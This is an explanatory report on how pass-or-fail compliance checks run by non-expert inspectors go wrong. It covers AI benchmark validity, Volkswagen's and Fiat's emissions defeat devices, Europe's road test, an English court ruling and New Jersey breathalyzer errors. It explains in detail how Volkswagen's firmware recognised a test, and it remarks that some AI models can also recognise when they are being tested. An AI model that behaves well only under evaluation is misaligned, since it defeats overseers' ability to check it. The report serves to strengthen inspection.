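# Designing AI compliance checks that non-expert inspectors can run without being fooled

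## Why inspectors are given pass-or-fail checks, and how such checks go wrong

A compliance check tests whether a company, product or site obeys a rule. Many checks end in a verdict, a simple result that an official can act on, such as a pass or a fail, a number above or below a limit, or a code that matches or does not match. The inspector, who runs or reads the check for the enforcing body, is usually not a specialist in the technology. City consumer officers, export inspectors, market surveillance staff and judges enforce rules about artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them have no training in how an AI model works or how to read the statistics of a safety test.

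Pass-or-fail checks let non-experts carry out inspections, but a simple verdict leaves out most of what a specialist would want to know. The company or person under inspection may learn what a check leaves out and exploit it. This is usually called gaming, which means changing a check's result without changing the property the check is meant to measure.

### Many sites and few specialists

Inspection agencies have few inspectors for the number of sites they cover. In the United States, 618 federal and 1,033 state workplace safety inspectors cover 12 million workplaces, according to union figures reported in *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026). That is about 7,300 workplaces for each inspector. The federal agency would need 191 years to visit every workplace in its charge once.

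AI enforcement is short of expertise as well as people. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, while national market surveillance authorities check other AI systems once they are on the market (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). These authorities can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Member states had until August 2025 to name them, along with a single point of contact, but by March 2026 the Commission's list showed contacts for only eight of the 27 countries. The law firm CMS puts the eventual number of authorities at around 2,000 and warns that each may interpret the Act differently (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*).

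Few such bodies can compete for people who understand the systems. The Commission's AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. National authorities may be worse off. "Most member states are almost broke," the European Parliament adviser Kai Zenner said in Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (2025). He added that regulators were losing technical talent to the companies.

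Someone has to turn technical evidence into a form that other people can use, and there are few settled ways of doing this for AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI with finance and healthcare, where auditors (people or firms that examine a system and report on it) have standard tools and metrics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes expert audits of the leading AI companies, partly because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expert judgement to interpret. It also warns that such audits could decline into "a checkbox exercise".

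### What a simple verdict does well

An inspector who only has to compare a meter reading with a limit can finish quickly and needs little training. Legal scholars have long weighed this kind of advantage against its drawbacks. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, from standards, whose content officials or courts settle afterwards. "Do not exceed 100 km/h" is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. With a rule, lawmakers do most of the hard thinking about what counts as a breach once, before enforcement begins. But a rule also prohibits some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct, which lawyers call over- and under-inclusiveness.

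Simple verdicts also help inspectors to treat like cases alike. Research for the UK's Food Standards Agency describes consistency as a matter of both principle and effectiveness, since a regulator's strategy depends in part on inspectors applying it in the same way everywhere. In food inspection, judgements can vary widely without anyone being dishonest. *Does Peer Review Work?* reports a randomised trial in the health department of Seattle and King County, in which pairs of inspectors visited restaurants and other premises together and scored them separately. They disagreed 60% of the time, despite seeing identical conditions. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found, in Florida records from 2003 to 2010, that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7–17.5% more violations than a repeat inspector did on a second visit. Inspectors also cite fewer violations at each successive stop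 in the day, which Harvard researchers attribute to fatigue (Food Safety News, *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations*, 2018).

Shorter forms do not fix this by themselves. In 2005 the Seattle department put roughly half of its code violations on a checklist and left inspectors to recall the rest. Daniel Ho, Sam Sherman and Phil Wyman then compared 15 violations whose definitions had stayed the same, across 95,087 inspections. Their Cato Institute summary, *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, reports that the checklist had no appreciable effect on what inspectors cited, although making a violation more prominent had a pronounced effect. Inspectors need much more judgment to mark a checklist item than to read a meter. Where simple checks do improve consistency, the gain probably comes more from measurement than from the simpler form.

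A definite limit also helps in court, because a judge can ask whether the instrument was working and what it showed instead of weighing an inspector's impression of a site. It leaves less room for favouritism and bribery too. An inspector who decides whether a kitchen is clean enough can go easy on a friend or take a bribe without leaving a trace, but with a recorded reading, the inspector would have to falsify a record. Some discretion remains, because someone still decides which sites to visit and when to go back.

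### From the property to the verdict

A verdict results from a series of substitutions, each of which loses information. A rule exists to protect some property, such as road safety. Nobody can directly observe how safe a passing car is, so lawmakers choose a proxy that officials can check instead, such as speed. A radar measures the car's speed, and an officer compares the measurement with a limit to reach a verdict.

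AI tests have the same structure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and broke each one down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer matches exactly, and the claim is whatever the test's developer then concludes about reasoning.

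A check misses whatever its proxy does not cover. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities in the AI Act. Hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact, accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage. An official could therefore see a model pass all of these benchmarks and learn nothing about the capabilities most relevant to losing control of it.

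A proxy may also track the wrong property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, was more like those from reasoning benchmarks than those from other bias benchmarks. A good BBQ score may therefore reflect good reasoning more than an absence of bias. These correlations cannot settle what a test measures, and safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, perhaps because their designers meant different things by the label. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias figure for a new commercial model, so an official may have no other bias score to compare it with.

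A measurement result leaves out the conditions of the test. JCGM (2012), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's guidance on pass-or-fail decisions, points out that even the length of a steel block cannot be observed directly. A technician infers it from a micrometer reading, allowing for temperature and the tool's calibration. With AI, the gap between test and use is wider. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Companies also keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

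Comparing a measurement with a limit discards the measurement's uncertainty. The check can produce a false pass, when something that breaks the rule passes, or a false fail, when something that follows the rule fails. JCGM notes that the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 50% when the measured value is very close to the limit. An authority can reduce one kind of error by moving the point at which it acts, but this increases the other kind.

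The guidance works this through for speeding. Suppose that a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading, that its errors follow a normal distribution, and that the limit is 100 km/h. Because a driver may contest the ticket in court, the police want to be 99.9% sure that the car was over the limit. That level of confidence corresponds to 3.09 standard uncertainties, so the lowest speed *v* at which they should write a ticket satisfies

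*v* − 100 = 3.09 × 0.02*v*, which gives *v* = 100 / (1 − 0.0618) ≈ 107 km/h.

The margin protects drivers who kept to the limit, but it also lets off most of those who were doing 103. A regulator more worried about accepting products that break the limit can put the margin on the other side and accept only products that measure well inside it. With a margin of two standard uncertainties, the chance that an accepted product breaks the limit is at most 2.3%. JCGM treats the choice as a business or policy decision. AI tests often don't report uncertainty at all. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

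The last step, from limit to verdict, discards the size of the breach. Readings of 108 and 148 km/h both fail, while readings of 60 and 106 both pass, although the driver with the 106 reading was very probably speeding.

### What a drop in fails can hide

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sites break the rule. The check fails 40 of these violators, but it also wrongly fails 95 of the 950 compliant sites. Later the violators work out how to pass, and the check fails only eight of them while still failing 95 compliant sites.

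| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Violators that fail | 40 | 8 |
| Violators that pass (false passes) | 10 | 42 |
| Compliant sites that fail (false fails) | 95 | 95 |
| Compliant sites that pass | 855 | 855 |
| All fails | 135 | 103 |
| All passes | 865 | 897 |
| False passes as a share of all passes | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Even if no site games the check, 95 of the 135 fails are false, because compliant sites far outnumber violators. A fail in this example is a good reason to look more closely but a poor basis for a fine. A pass is much more reliable, with only 10 of 865 wrong.

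When sites game a check, a pass gives the inspector almost no information. A site picked at random has a 5% chance of breaking the rule before inspection, and a site that passes the gamed check still has a 4.7% chance.

The inspector, however, sees only that fails have dropped from 135 to 103, which looks like success. If the agency's analysts assume the check still catches 80% of violators and still wrongly fails 10% of compliant sites, they will solve 0.8*n* + 0.1(1,000 − *n*) = 103, where *n* is the number of violators, and conclude that about four are left when there are still 50. The violators the check misses are among the passes, which an inspector ordinarily has no reason to reopen.

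Pass-or-fail checks can go wrong even when inspectors are careful. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, observe that online-safety regulation in the UK and the EU increasingly treats single numbers as evidence of compliance, and that such a number becomes a target once a regulator announces it. A stricter limit does not always fix this, because the right limit depends on how easily parties can game the test.

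### Five places where a check can break

A check can give the wrong verdict for reasons that lie in the object, the people, the instrument or the reach of the rule:

1. The object behaves differently under test from the way it behaves in ordinary use.
2. The audited party presents a different object from the one that it sells or uses.
3. The person who reports the result has a reason to mislead.
4. The instrument is wrong, whether through a fault, poor calibration or a mistake in its software.
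5. The party escapes the scope of the check, so that nobody applies it.

An instrument can give wrong results even when everyone is honest, and its errors can harm compliant parties as easily as they help violators. Escape from scope is the hardest failure to see in an agency's own figures, because a site that never undergoes the check neither passes nor fails and would not appear in the table above.

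Burnat and Davidson list six points of attack in audits of online platforms, some of which fit these five. Sampling error, for instance, is a fault in the instrument. Their list also includes lobbying over the test procedure and its thresholds. A company that lobbies successfully does not need to deceive an inspector, because the check works as written and the weakness is in the rule.

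## Volkswagen's diesel cars, which recognised the emissions test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars that could detect an emissions test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars turned full emission controls on only during the test. Volkswagen admitted installing such software in 11 million vehicles and has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* (2026).

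Software like this is a defeat device, a part or program that weakens emission controls outside test conditions. The laboratories' instruments worked and their technicians followed the procedure, but the cars that passed the test polluted far more on the road.

### The laboratory test

A technician puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn against resistance while the car stays in place. A driver then follows a published profile that sets the car's speed at each second. The main American profile, FTP-75, imitates a city route with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 17.77 km at an average of 34 km/h. Instruments measure the pollutants in the exhaust, including nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases that are hard to control in diesel engines. The laboratory calculates the grams emitted per kilometre and compares them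 with a legal limit.

An official can use the result without knowing how the engine works. Every manufacturer faces the same test, and an independent laboratory can repeat it. The fixed profile also removes differences in traffic, weather and driving style that would make cars hard to compare.

But because the profile is fixed and public, a manufacturer also knows in advance what the car will be doing at every moment of the test. Engineers call exploiting this knowledge "cycle beating", and it predates the Volkswagen case. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the tests did not detect the excess. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

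### How the software recognised a test

The most detailed public account of Volkswagen's software comes from Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017). They examined the firmware, or built-in software, of an engine computer that Bosch made for Volkswagen and other carmakers. Volkswagen's version worked in three steps:

1. When the engine started, the software went into test mode if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any journey meets these conditions.
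2. Once the car was moving, the software tracked the time elapsed and the distance covered. It compared them with several stored profiles, each made of two curves that gave the smallest and largest distance a car on a particular test could have covered by that time.
3. If the distance ever fell outside a profile's two curves, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the journey. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched to road mode.

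In symbols, let *d*(*s*) be the distance covered by time *s*, and let *Lᵢ* and *Uᵢ* be the lower and upper curves of profile *i*. The car could stay in test mode at time *t* only if, for at least one profile,

*Lᵢ*(*s*) ≤ *d*(*s*) ≤ *Uᵢ*(*s*) for every *s* up to *t*.

A timer and a count of engine revolutions could also end test mode.

The software could sometimes be wrong about whether the car was being tested, as long as it never mistook a test for an ordinary journey. That mistake could have lost Volkswagen its approval to sell the car. If the software mistook an ordinary journey for a test, the car only ran cleanly for a while instead of using the manufacturer's preferred settings. The software therefore treated every journey as a test until the evidence ruled this out.

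Volkswagen's engineers kept refining the design. Engine documentation from 2005 has no distance profiles, while versions from 2007 have five and those from 2009 have seven. Passat firmware released in December 2014, when California's air regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions, has ten. Some of these profiles were very loose, and one matched ten different official tests. For the loose profiles, the software also checked the steering. It ruled a profile out if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from centre for about a second, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

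Bosch's documentation calls the recognition function the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. The name probably reflects the function's original purpose. In the earliest documents, the function affects only fuel injection and fuel pressure, and diesel engines are noisy partly because of how they inject fuel. Later documents also connect it to exhaust treatment, under the same name. An official reading the documentation would have found what looked like a noise setting.

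### What changed outside the test

The engine computer used one group of settings in test mode and another in road mode. These included settings for fuel injection and for exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine. Recirculation greatly reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the car's particulate filter.

A manufacturer could therefore make its filters last longer by letting its cars emit more nitrogen oxides on the road. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the company had to make it last 120,000. The test results showed that cleaner settings were technically possible, but Volkswagen would have had to spend more on hardware or accept more repairs.

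### Searching the firmware

Contag and colleagues also wrote CurveDiff, a program that looks for the same design in other firmware. They collected firmware files from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify engine software. CurveDiff searches each file for code that looks up two curves at the same elapsed time and checks whether the distance covered lies between them. It then extracts the curves and compares them with the published tests.

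The program successfully analysed 924 of 963 firmware files and found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44% of those analysed. The files spanned eight years and more than a dozen models. At least one profile was active in 333 of the 406, while in the rest the manufacturer had set the curves so that no journey could match. The researchers confirmed that the recognition function changed the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 files. They did not check every emission control this way, so more than 247 files may have a working defeat device.

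The 44% is not an estimate of how many Volkswagens cheated, because the files were a convenience sample and many were versions of the same software. Some of the files with matching profiles date from 2016, after the scandal broke, but those cars did not necessarily still cheat, since other settings could have disabled the effect.

CurveDiff took less than two minutes per file on average, far faster than a laboratory test. But it needed the firmware, and the researchers had to reconstruct much of the firmware's meaning from documents that Bosch had never published. An inspector with only the car and its exhaust readings could not have done this analysis. CurveDiff also finds only one kind of defeat device.

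### Fiat Chrysler's timer

The Fiat 500X used a Bosch engine computer of the same family, but Contag and colleagues found a timer in it instead of distance profiles.

The car's catalyst trapped nitrogen oxides and filled up within 30 to 300 seconds. To empty it, the engine burned a richer fuel mixture for 2 to 10 seconds, which used more fuel and added soot to the filter. Fiat's software had two sets of rules for when to do this, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes) after the engine started, and only until the car had used 1.3 litres of fuel. Once either limit was reached, only the real-driving rules applied, and the engine cleaned the catalyst less often.

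Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A timer can cheat the test without such a mechanism because official tests are short. It treats a test in the same way as the first half hour of an ordinary drive. This makes the design harder to identify as a cheat, because engines have legitimate reasons to run differently when cold or newly started. Contag and colleagues still classed the timer as a defeat device, although the company had not acknowledged one when they wrote.

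### The road measurements that exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's cheating came to light through a small research project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable analysers and drove them over five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014)). The routes were a highway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and one route through the centre of each of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The team also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the standard test at the state regulator's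 laboratory, and West Virginia University later confirmed that these two were Volkswagens (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015)).

The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Method of controlling nitrogen oxides | Laboratory result | Result on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, "Vehicle A" | Storage catalyst | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
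| Volkswagen, "Vehicle B" | Urea injected into the exhaust | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another maker's car, "Vehicle C" | Urea injected into the exhaust | Not tested there | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

Vehicle A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. A cold engine could not explain the difference, because cold engines usually emit more and only the laboratory test included a cold start. The team had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

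However, high road emissions did not prove that anyone had cheated. Vehicle C also exceeded the limit tenfold on the mountain road, where the engine ran under conditions that the standard test does not cover. Vehicle B averaged six times the limit on its long trip but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Thompson and colleagues cautioned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars.

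The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the report. In the notice, which Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes at length, the agency described a software "switch" that detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. Outside the test, nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the compliant level, depending on the type of driving. Manufacturers had to list every device that changes how the emission controls work, but Volkswagen had not declared the switch in its applications for approval. The regulator's knowledge of the software thus depended on what the company chose to disclose.

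According to ICCT (2015), US regulators ran their own confirmatory tests on about 15% of vehicles, while European authorities ran none before approving a car. More laboratory tests of this kind would not have helped much, because a test that uses the published profile gives the software the same signals as the manufacturer's own test. The road trips exposed Volkswagen because their times and distances did not match any stored profile.

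### Europe's road test

European regulators had begun to design a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) gathered measurements of 15 diesel cars on 97 trips covering 6,400 km, and most of its European data came from members of the working group preparing the new test. From September 2017, new car models had to pass the road test as well as the laboratory test.

A technician attaches a portable analyser to the exhaust and drives on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes. The trip must include urban, rural and motorway driving in roughly equal shares, with at least 16 km of each. Temperature, altitude and total climb must stay within set ranges. Software then checks the speed record and rejects trips that had too much hard acceleration or were too gentle. If the trip is valid, the average emissions are compared with the limit, as in the laboratory.

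These conditions are needed because road measurements vary so much. Vehicle B's emissions on its long trip averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre with a standard deviation of 0.21, while repeated laboratory tests of the same car differed by only a few thousandths of a gram. Without rules about the trip, a manufacturer could choose an easy route, or a regulator could choose one on which no car would pass.

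The rules also allow a margin, called a conformity factor, by which road emissions may exceed the laboratory limit. The European limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, so the allowance works out as follows:

| New models approved from | Conformity factor | Allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
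| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The factor of 2.1 was partly a concession to manufacturers, who said they needed time to redesign their cars. The later factors are meant to cover only the error of portable analysers. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the early factors in court as a hidden relaxation of the limit. They won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

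In independent measurements, diesel cars approved under the road test have generally emitted much less nitrogen oxide than earlier models built to the same limit. The test probably caused a good part of this reduction, although manufacturers also faced lawsuits and closer scrutiny in those years, and exhaust treatment improved.

Both of the designs that Contag and colleagues found would have trouble cheating on a road test. Volkswagen's software would have no stored profile for an unknown route, and Fiat's timer would run out with more than an hour of driving left. But the conditions for a valid trip are public and an engine computer can measure most of them, so a manufacturer could keep the emissions controls working within the permitted range of temperature, altitude and acceleration and weaken them outside it. Environmental groups such as Transport & Environment have objected that this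 range excludes ordinary driving, including hard acceleration. The manufacturer also runs or pays for the approval tests, which raises the problem of auditors' incentives.

Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, and they have far more signals to work with than a car does. Even for cars, the road test has made the inspector's job harder. The inspector still compares one number with one limit, but whether the number counts now depends on calculations about the trip that few inspectors could check by hand.

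A road test of exhaust gases also misses pollution from other parts of the car. Europe's Euro 7 rules set the first legal limits on particles from brakes and tyres, as well as minimum standards for battery life. The rules have applied to newly approved models since 29 November 2026 and will cover all new cars a year later (The Portugal Brief's *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles* (2026)).

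### What counts as a defeat device in England

The Volkswagen software was an easy case in law because it existed to recognise a test. Many other diesel cars also emit more on the road than in the laboratory, and courts have had to decide when the difference is illegal. The largest English case involves about 1.6 million claimants and many manufacturers. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample vehicles built between 2012 and 2017 by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën.

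The manufacturers won on most points in the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). According to a summary of the judgment, both sides agreed that these cars did not have to meet the test's emission limits outside the test. The law required cars to pass in the laboratory and prohibited defeat devices, so a car without a defeat device could lawfully exceed the limit on the road.

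The outcome therefore depended on the definition of a defeat device. American rules define it mainly by its effect, as a device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with some exceptions. The European wording is very similar, but the High Court read it as covering only devices that sense some feature of the test and whose purpose is to make the controls work better during the test than outside it. Under that reading, evidence that a car's controls weakened on the road was not enough to show that it had a defeat device.

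The court did find against a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars, which the company had removed in a December 2015 update, and against a fuel injection strategy in some older Peugeot-Citroën cars. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge was not persuaded that the Mercedes device had made the emission controls less effective. Mercedes disputes the finding against it.

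Under a broader definition, the court would have found more defeat devices, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer. Most of the allegations would still have failed, partly for lack of evidence. The claimants had to prove that each device made the controls less effective, and the court held that analysis on paper would usually not be enough without test data. The test data were also hard to interpret because an engine has many interacting settings, and the judge found none of the experts' methods for isolating the effect of one setting entirely satisfactory.

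A definition based on purpose protects manufacturers whose engines need different settings in some conditions, such as very cold weather. It also makes a defeat device much harder to prove from outside the car. A road measurement can show a large gap but not the reason for it, which may be visible only in software and documents that the manufacturer holds. The claimants' lawyers at Leigh Day (2026) argue that the ruling separates British law from the law in much of Europe, because the judge declined to follow several decisions of the EU's highest court.

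In October 2026 the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Their lawyers have said they intend to apply directly to the Court of Appeal instead. The July ruling did not deal with compensation, and Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has since argued in a London court that its customers suffered no loss.

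## Breathalyzers, whose printed number depends on work the officer cannot see

A driver who blows into a police breathalyzer has little control over the result and cannot rig the test with hidden software, as Volkswagen did. When breath tests have gone wrong on a large scale, the cause has mostly been the instrument or the agency that maintained it. The errors that were discovered put innocent people at risk of conviction, many of whom had lawyers with a reason to look for faults.

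In New Jersey, driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more is an offence in itself. Under the law in force in 2008, a reading of 0.10% or more raised a first offender's licence suspension from three months to between seven and twelve months. Claims Journal's *N.J. Court Ruling Could Affect 10,000 Drunk Driving Cases* (2007) reports that judges hear these cases without juries and have almost no leeway once they accept the reading. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) gives a very detailed public account of how one breathalyzer, Draeger's Alcotest 7110, produces such a reading.

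### From a breath to a number

Police use an evidential breath test, one that a court will accept as proof, after they have arrested a driver and taken them to a station. With the Alcotest, the test runs as follows:

1. The officer watches the driver for 20 minutes, because alcohol left in the mouth would raise the reading. The software refuses to start any earlier.
2. The machine samples the room air and then tests vapour from a solution with a known strength of 0.10%. It goes no further unless it reads the vapour as between 0.095% and 0.105%.
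3. The driver blows one long breath. The machine accepts it only if it contains at least 1.5 litres, lasts at least 4.5 seconds, and reaches a point where the alcohol level has almost stopped rising, which indicates air from deep in the lungs.
4. The machine clears its chamber, waits two minutes and asks for a second breath.
5. If the two breaths give results that are too far apart, the machine asks for a third.
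6. The machine tests the known solution again and prints a report.

The machine measures each breath in two ways. Alcohol absorbs infrared light, so the amount of light absorbed shows how much alcohol the breath contains. A fuel cell also oxidises the alcohol in a small part of the same breath, which produces an electric current. Two breaths therefore give four readings. The machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so it prints a lowest reading of 0.079% as 0.07%.

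The officer types in the driver's details and follows prompts on a screen. In 2008, more than 5,000 people in New Jersey were certified to do this. The job requires no scientific skill. The court considered the officer's small role an advantage over older breathalyzers, some of which relied on the officer to judge a colour. But the officer cannot tell whether the software combines the readings properly or whether the last person to calibrate the machine did it correctly.

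### The assumed ratio of blood to breath

New Jersey's limit applies to alcohol in the blood, so the machine has to convert its measurement. It assumes that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The real ratio varies between people, and in one person from time to time. Denbeaux, Kahl and colleagues, in *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, cite reported values from 1,900 to 2,400. If a driver's true ratio is *R*, then

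*reading* = *true blood alcohol* × 2,100 / *R*.

The same person, with the same amount of alcohol in the blood, can therefore fall on either side of the limit:

| True ratio at the time of the test | Blood alcohol of 0.076% (legal) | Blood alcohol of 0.085% (illegal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | Reads 0.084%, prints 0.08%: a false fail | Reads 0.094%, prints 0.09% |
| 2,100 | Reads 0.076%, prints 0.07% | Reads 0.085%, prints 0.08% |
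| 2,400 | Reads 0.067%, prints 0.06% | Reads 0.074%, prints 0.07%: a false pass |

False passes are much more common than false fails. The Supreme Court of New Jersey found overwhelming evidence that the 2,100 ratio understates blood alcohol in the vast majority of people. In studies that compared blood with breath, it would have wrongly put only a tiny number of people over the limit. The ratio favours the driver, as does the margin that police allow on a speed radar. Denbeaux and colleagues report that Great Britain uses a ratio of 2,300, which would turn a New Jersey reading of 0.075% into 0.082%.

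Drivers can also change the reading by changing how they breathe. According to research that Denbeaux and colleagues cite, hyperventilating for 20 seconds lowers the alcohol in the breath by 11%, while holding the breath for 30 seconds raises it by 16%. A driver at 0.085% who hyperventilated could lower the reading to about 0.076% and pass. Drivers have few other ways to game the test, and an officer who is watching closely would probably notice this one.

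### Two breaths and a tolerance

Testing a second breath allows the readings to be compared. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, something may be wrong with the sample or the machine. The court required all four readings to lie within 0.005 percentage points of their average, or within 5% of it, whichever range is wider.

The opinion gives an example in which the first breath reads 0.089% by infrared and 0.080% by fuel cell, and the second reads 0.091% and 0.084%. The average is 0.086%, so all four readings must fall in the range from 0.081% to 0.091%. The 0.080% reading is outside that range, so the result is invalid.

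New Jersey's software at the time would have accepted those readings, because its tolerance was twice as wide. It would have printed 0.08%, enough for a conviction. An earlier version had used the narrower tolerance, but in 2003 a trial judge described it in a way that accidentally doubled it. Thomas Brettell, the state's head of forensic science, knew that the judge's arithmetic was wrong. The state had Draeger reprogram the machines to use the wider tolerance anyway, partly because critics had complained about how often the machine rejected results and required a third breath.

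After the change, almost no tests required a third breath. The state had loosened the definition of agreement, which made the machine look more consistent to anyone who only counted rejected tests. The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered the state to restore the narrower range and to recheck the two-breath results in the pending cases it had put on hold. Results outside the range could no longer prove that a driver was over the limit.

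Even a narrow tolerance cannot detect an error that affects every reading equally. If a driver's true ratio is 1,900, all four readings will be about 10% too high and will still agree with one another.

### How the defence obtained the source code

The *Chun* case began when 20 drivers charged in Middlesex County challenged the Alcotest. The state's highest court appointed Michael Patrick King, a retired judge, to hear the evidence. Over four months, 11 witnesses testified for the state and two experts for the defence. Draeger refused to release the machine's source code, the instructions its programmers had written, so King had to rely on black-box tests, in which technicians give the machine samples of known strength and check whether it reports them correctly. He concluded in February 2007 that the machine was generally reliable but needed some changes. He also suggested that judges be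 allowed to consider other evidence when a reading was close to the limit, Claims Journal reported.

The court saw the logic of black-box testing, since if a machine keeps giving the right answer, nobody may need to know how it works. But when Draeger joined the case as a party in March 2007, the judges took the opportunity to send the matter back to King so that the defendants could have the code analysed at their own expense (Supreme Court of New Jersey, *State v. Chun*, 2007). The defendants hired Base One Technologies, and Draeger hired SysTest Labs.

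Defendants elsewhere had less success. Minnesota's supreme court first ruled that defendants could see a breath tester's code, but an appeals court later refused access because the defendants had not shown that the code might bear on their guilt. *More on Access to Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2009) points out that the state itself owned that code. Defendants can hardly say which part of the code matters if they have not seen it. In *Seeking the Source*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues argue that the US Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to the code.

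### What the reviewers found and missed

Linux Today's *Secret breathalyzer source code has 19400 errors* quotes Base One's scathing complaints about sections marked "temporary, for now" and the absence of any recognised development standard. The error count is less alarming than it sounds, because Lint, the automated tool that produced it, flags questionable style as well as real faults.

Base One also made an important mistake about how the software weights readings. The machine takes an infrared reading every quarter of a second. Schneier quotes the finding in *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector* that the software averages the first two readings, then averages that result with the third, and so on. Base One said this would give the first reading more weight, but the last reading counts most. With three readings *a*, *b* and *c*, for example, the result is *a*/4 + *b*/4 +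 *c*/2. The court considered this sensible because the end of a breath contains the deepest air.

SysTest, which reviewed the code for Draeger, agreed with some of the criticism. According to a defence account quoted on Slashdot, it found that the programmers had followed no defined standard and that the code had grown more complex over many versions. Draeger and the state replied that untidy code can still give correct results.

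Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, brought to light the only fault that could make the machine print a wrong number. Three breaths produce six readings, but the software had space for only four. One of the extra values overwrote the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest valid one, the machine ignored it and reported the next lowest, which could only hurt the driver. The doubled tolerance had made the fault rarer by nearly eliminating third breaths.

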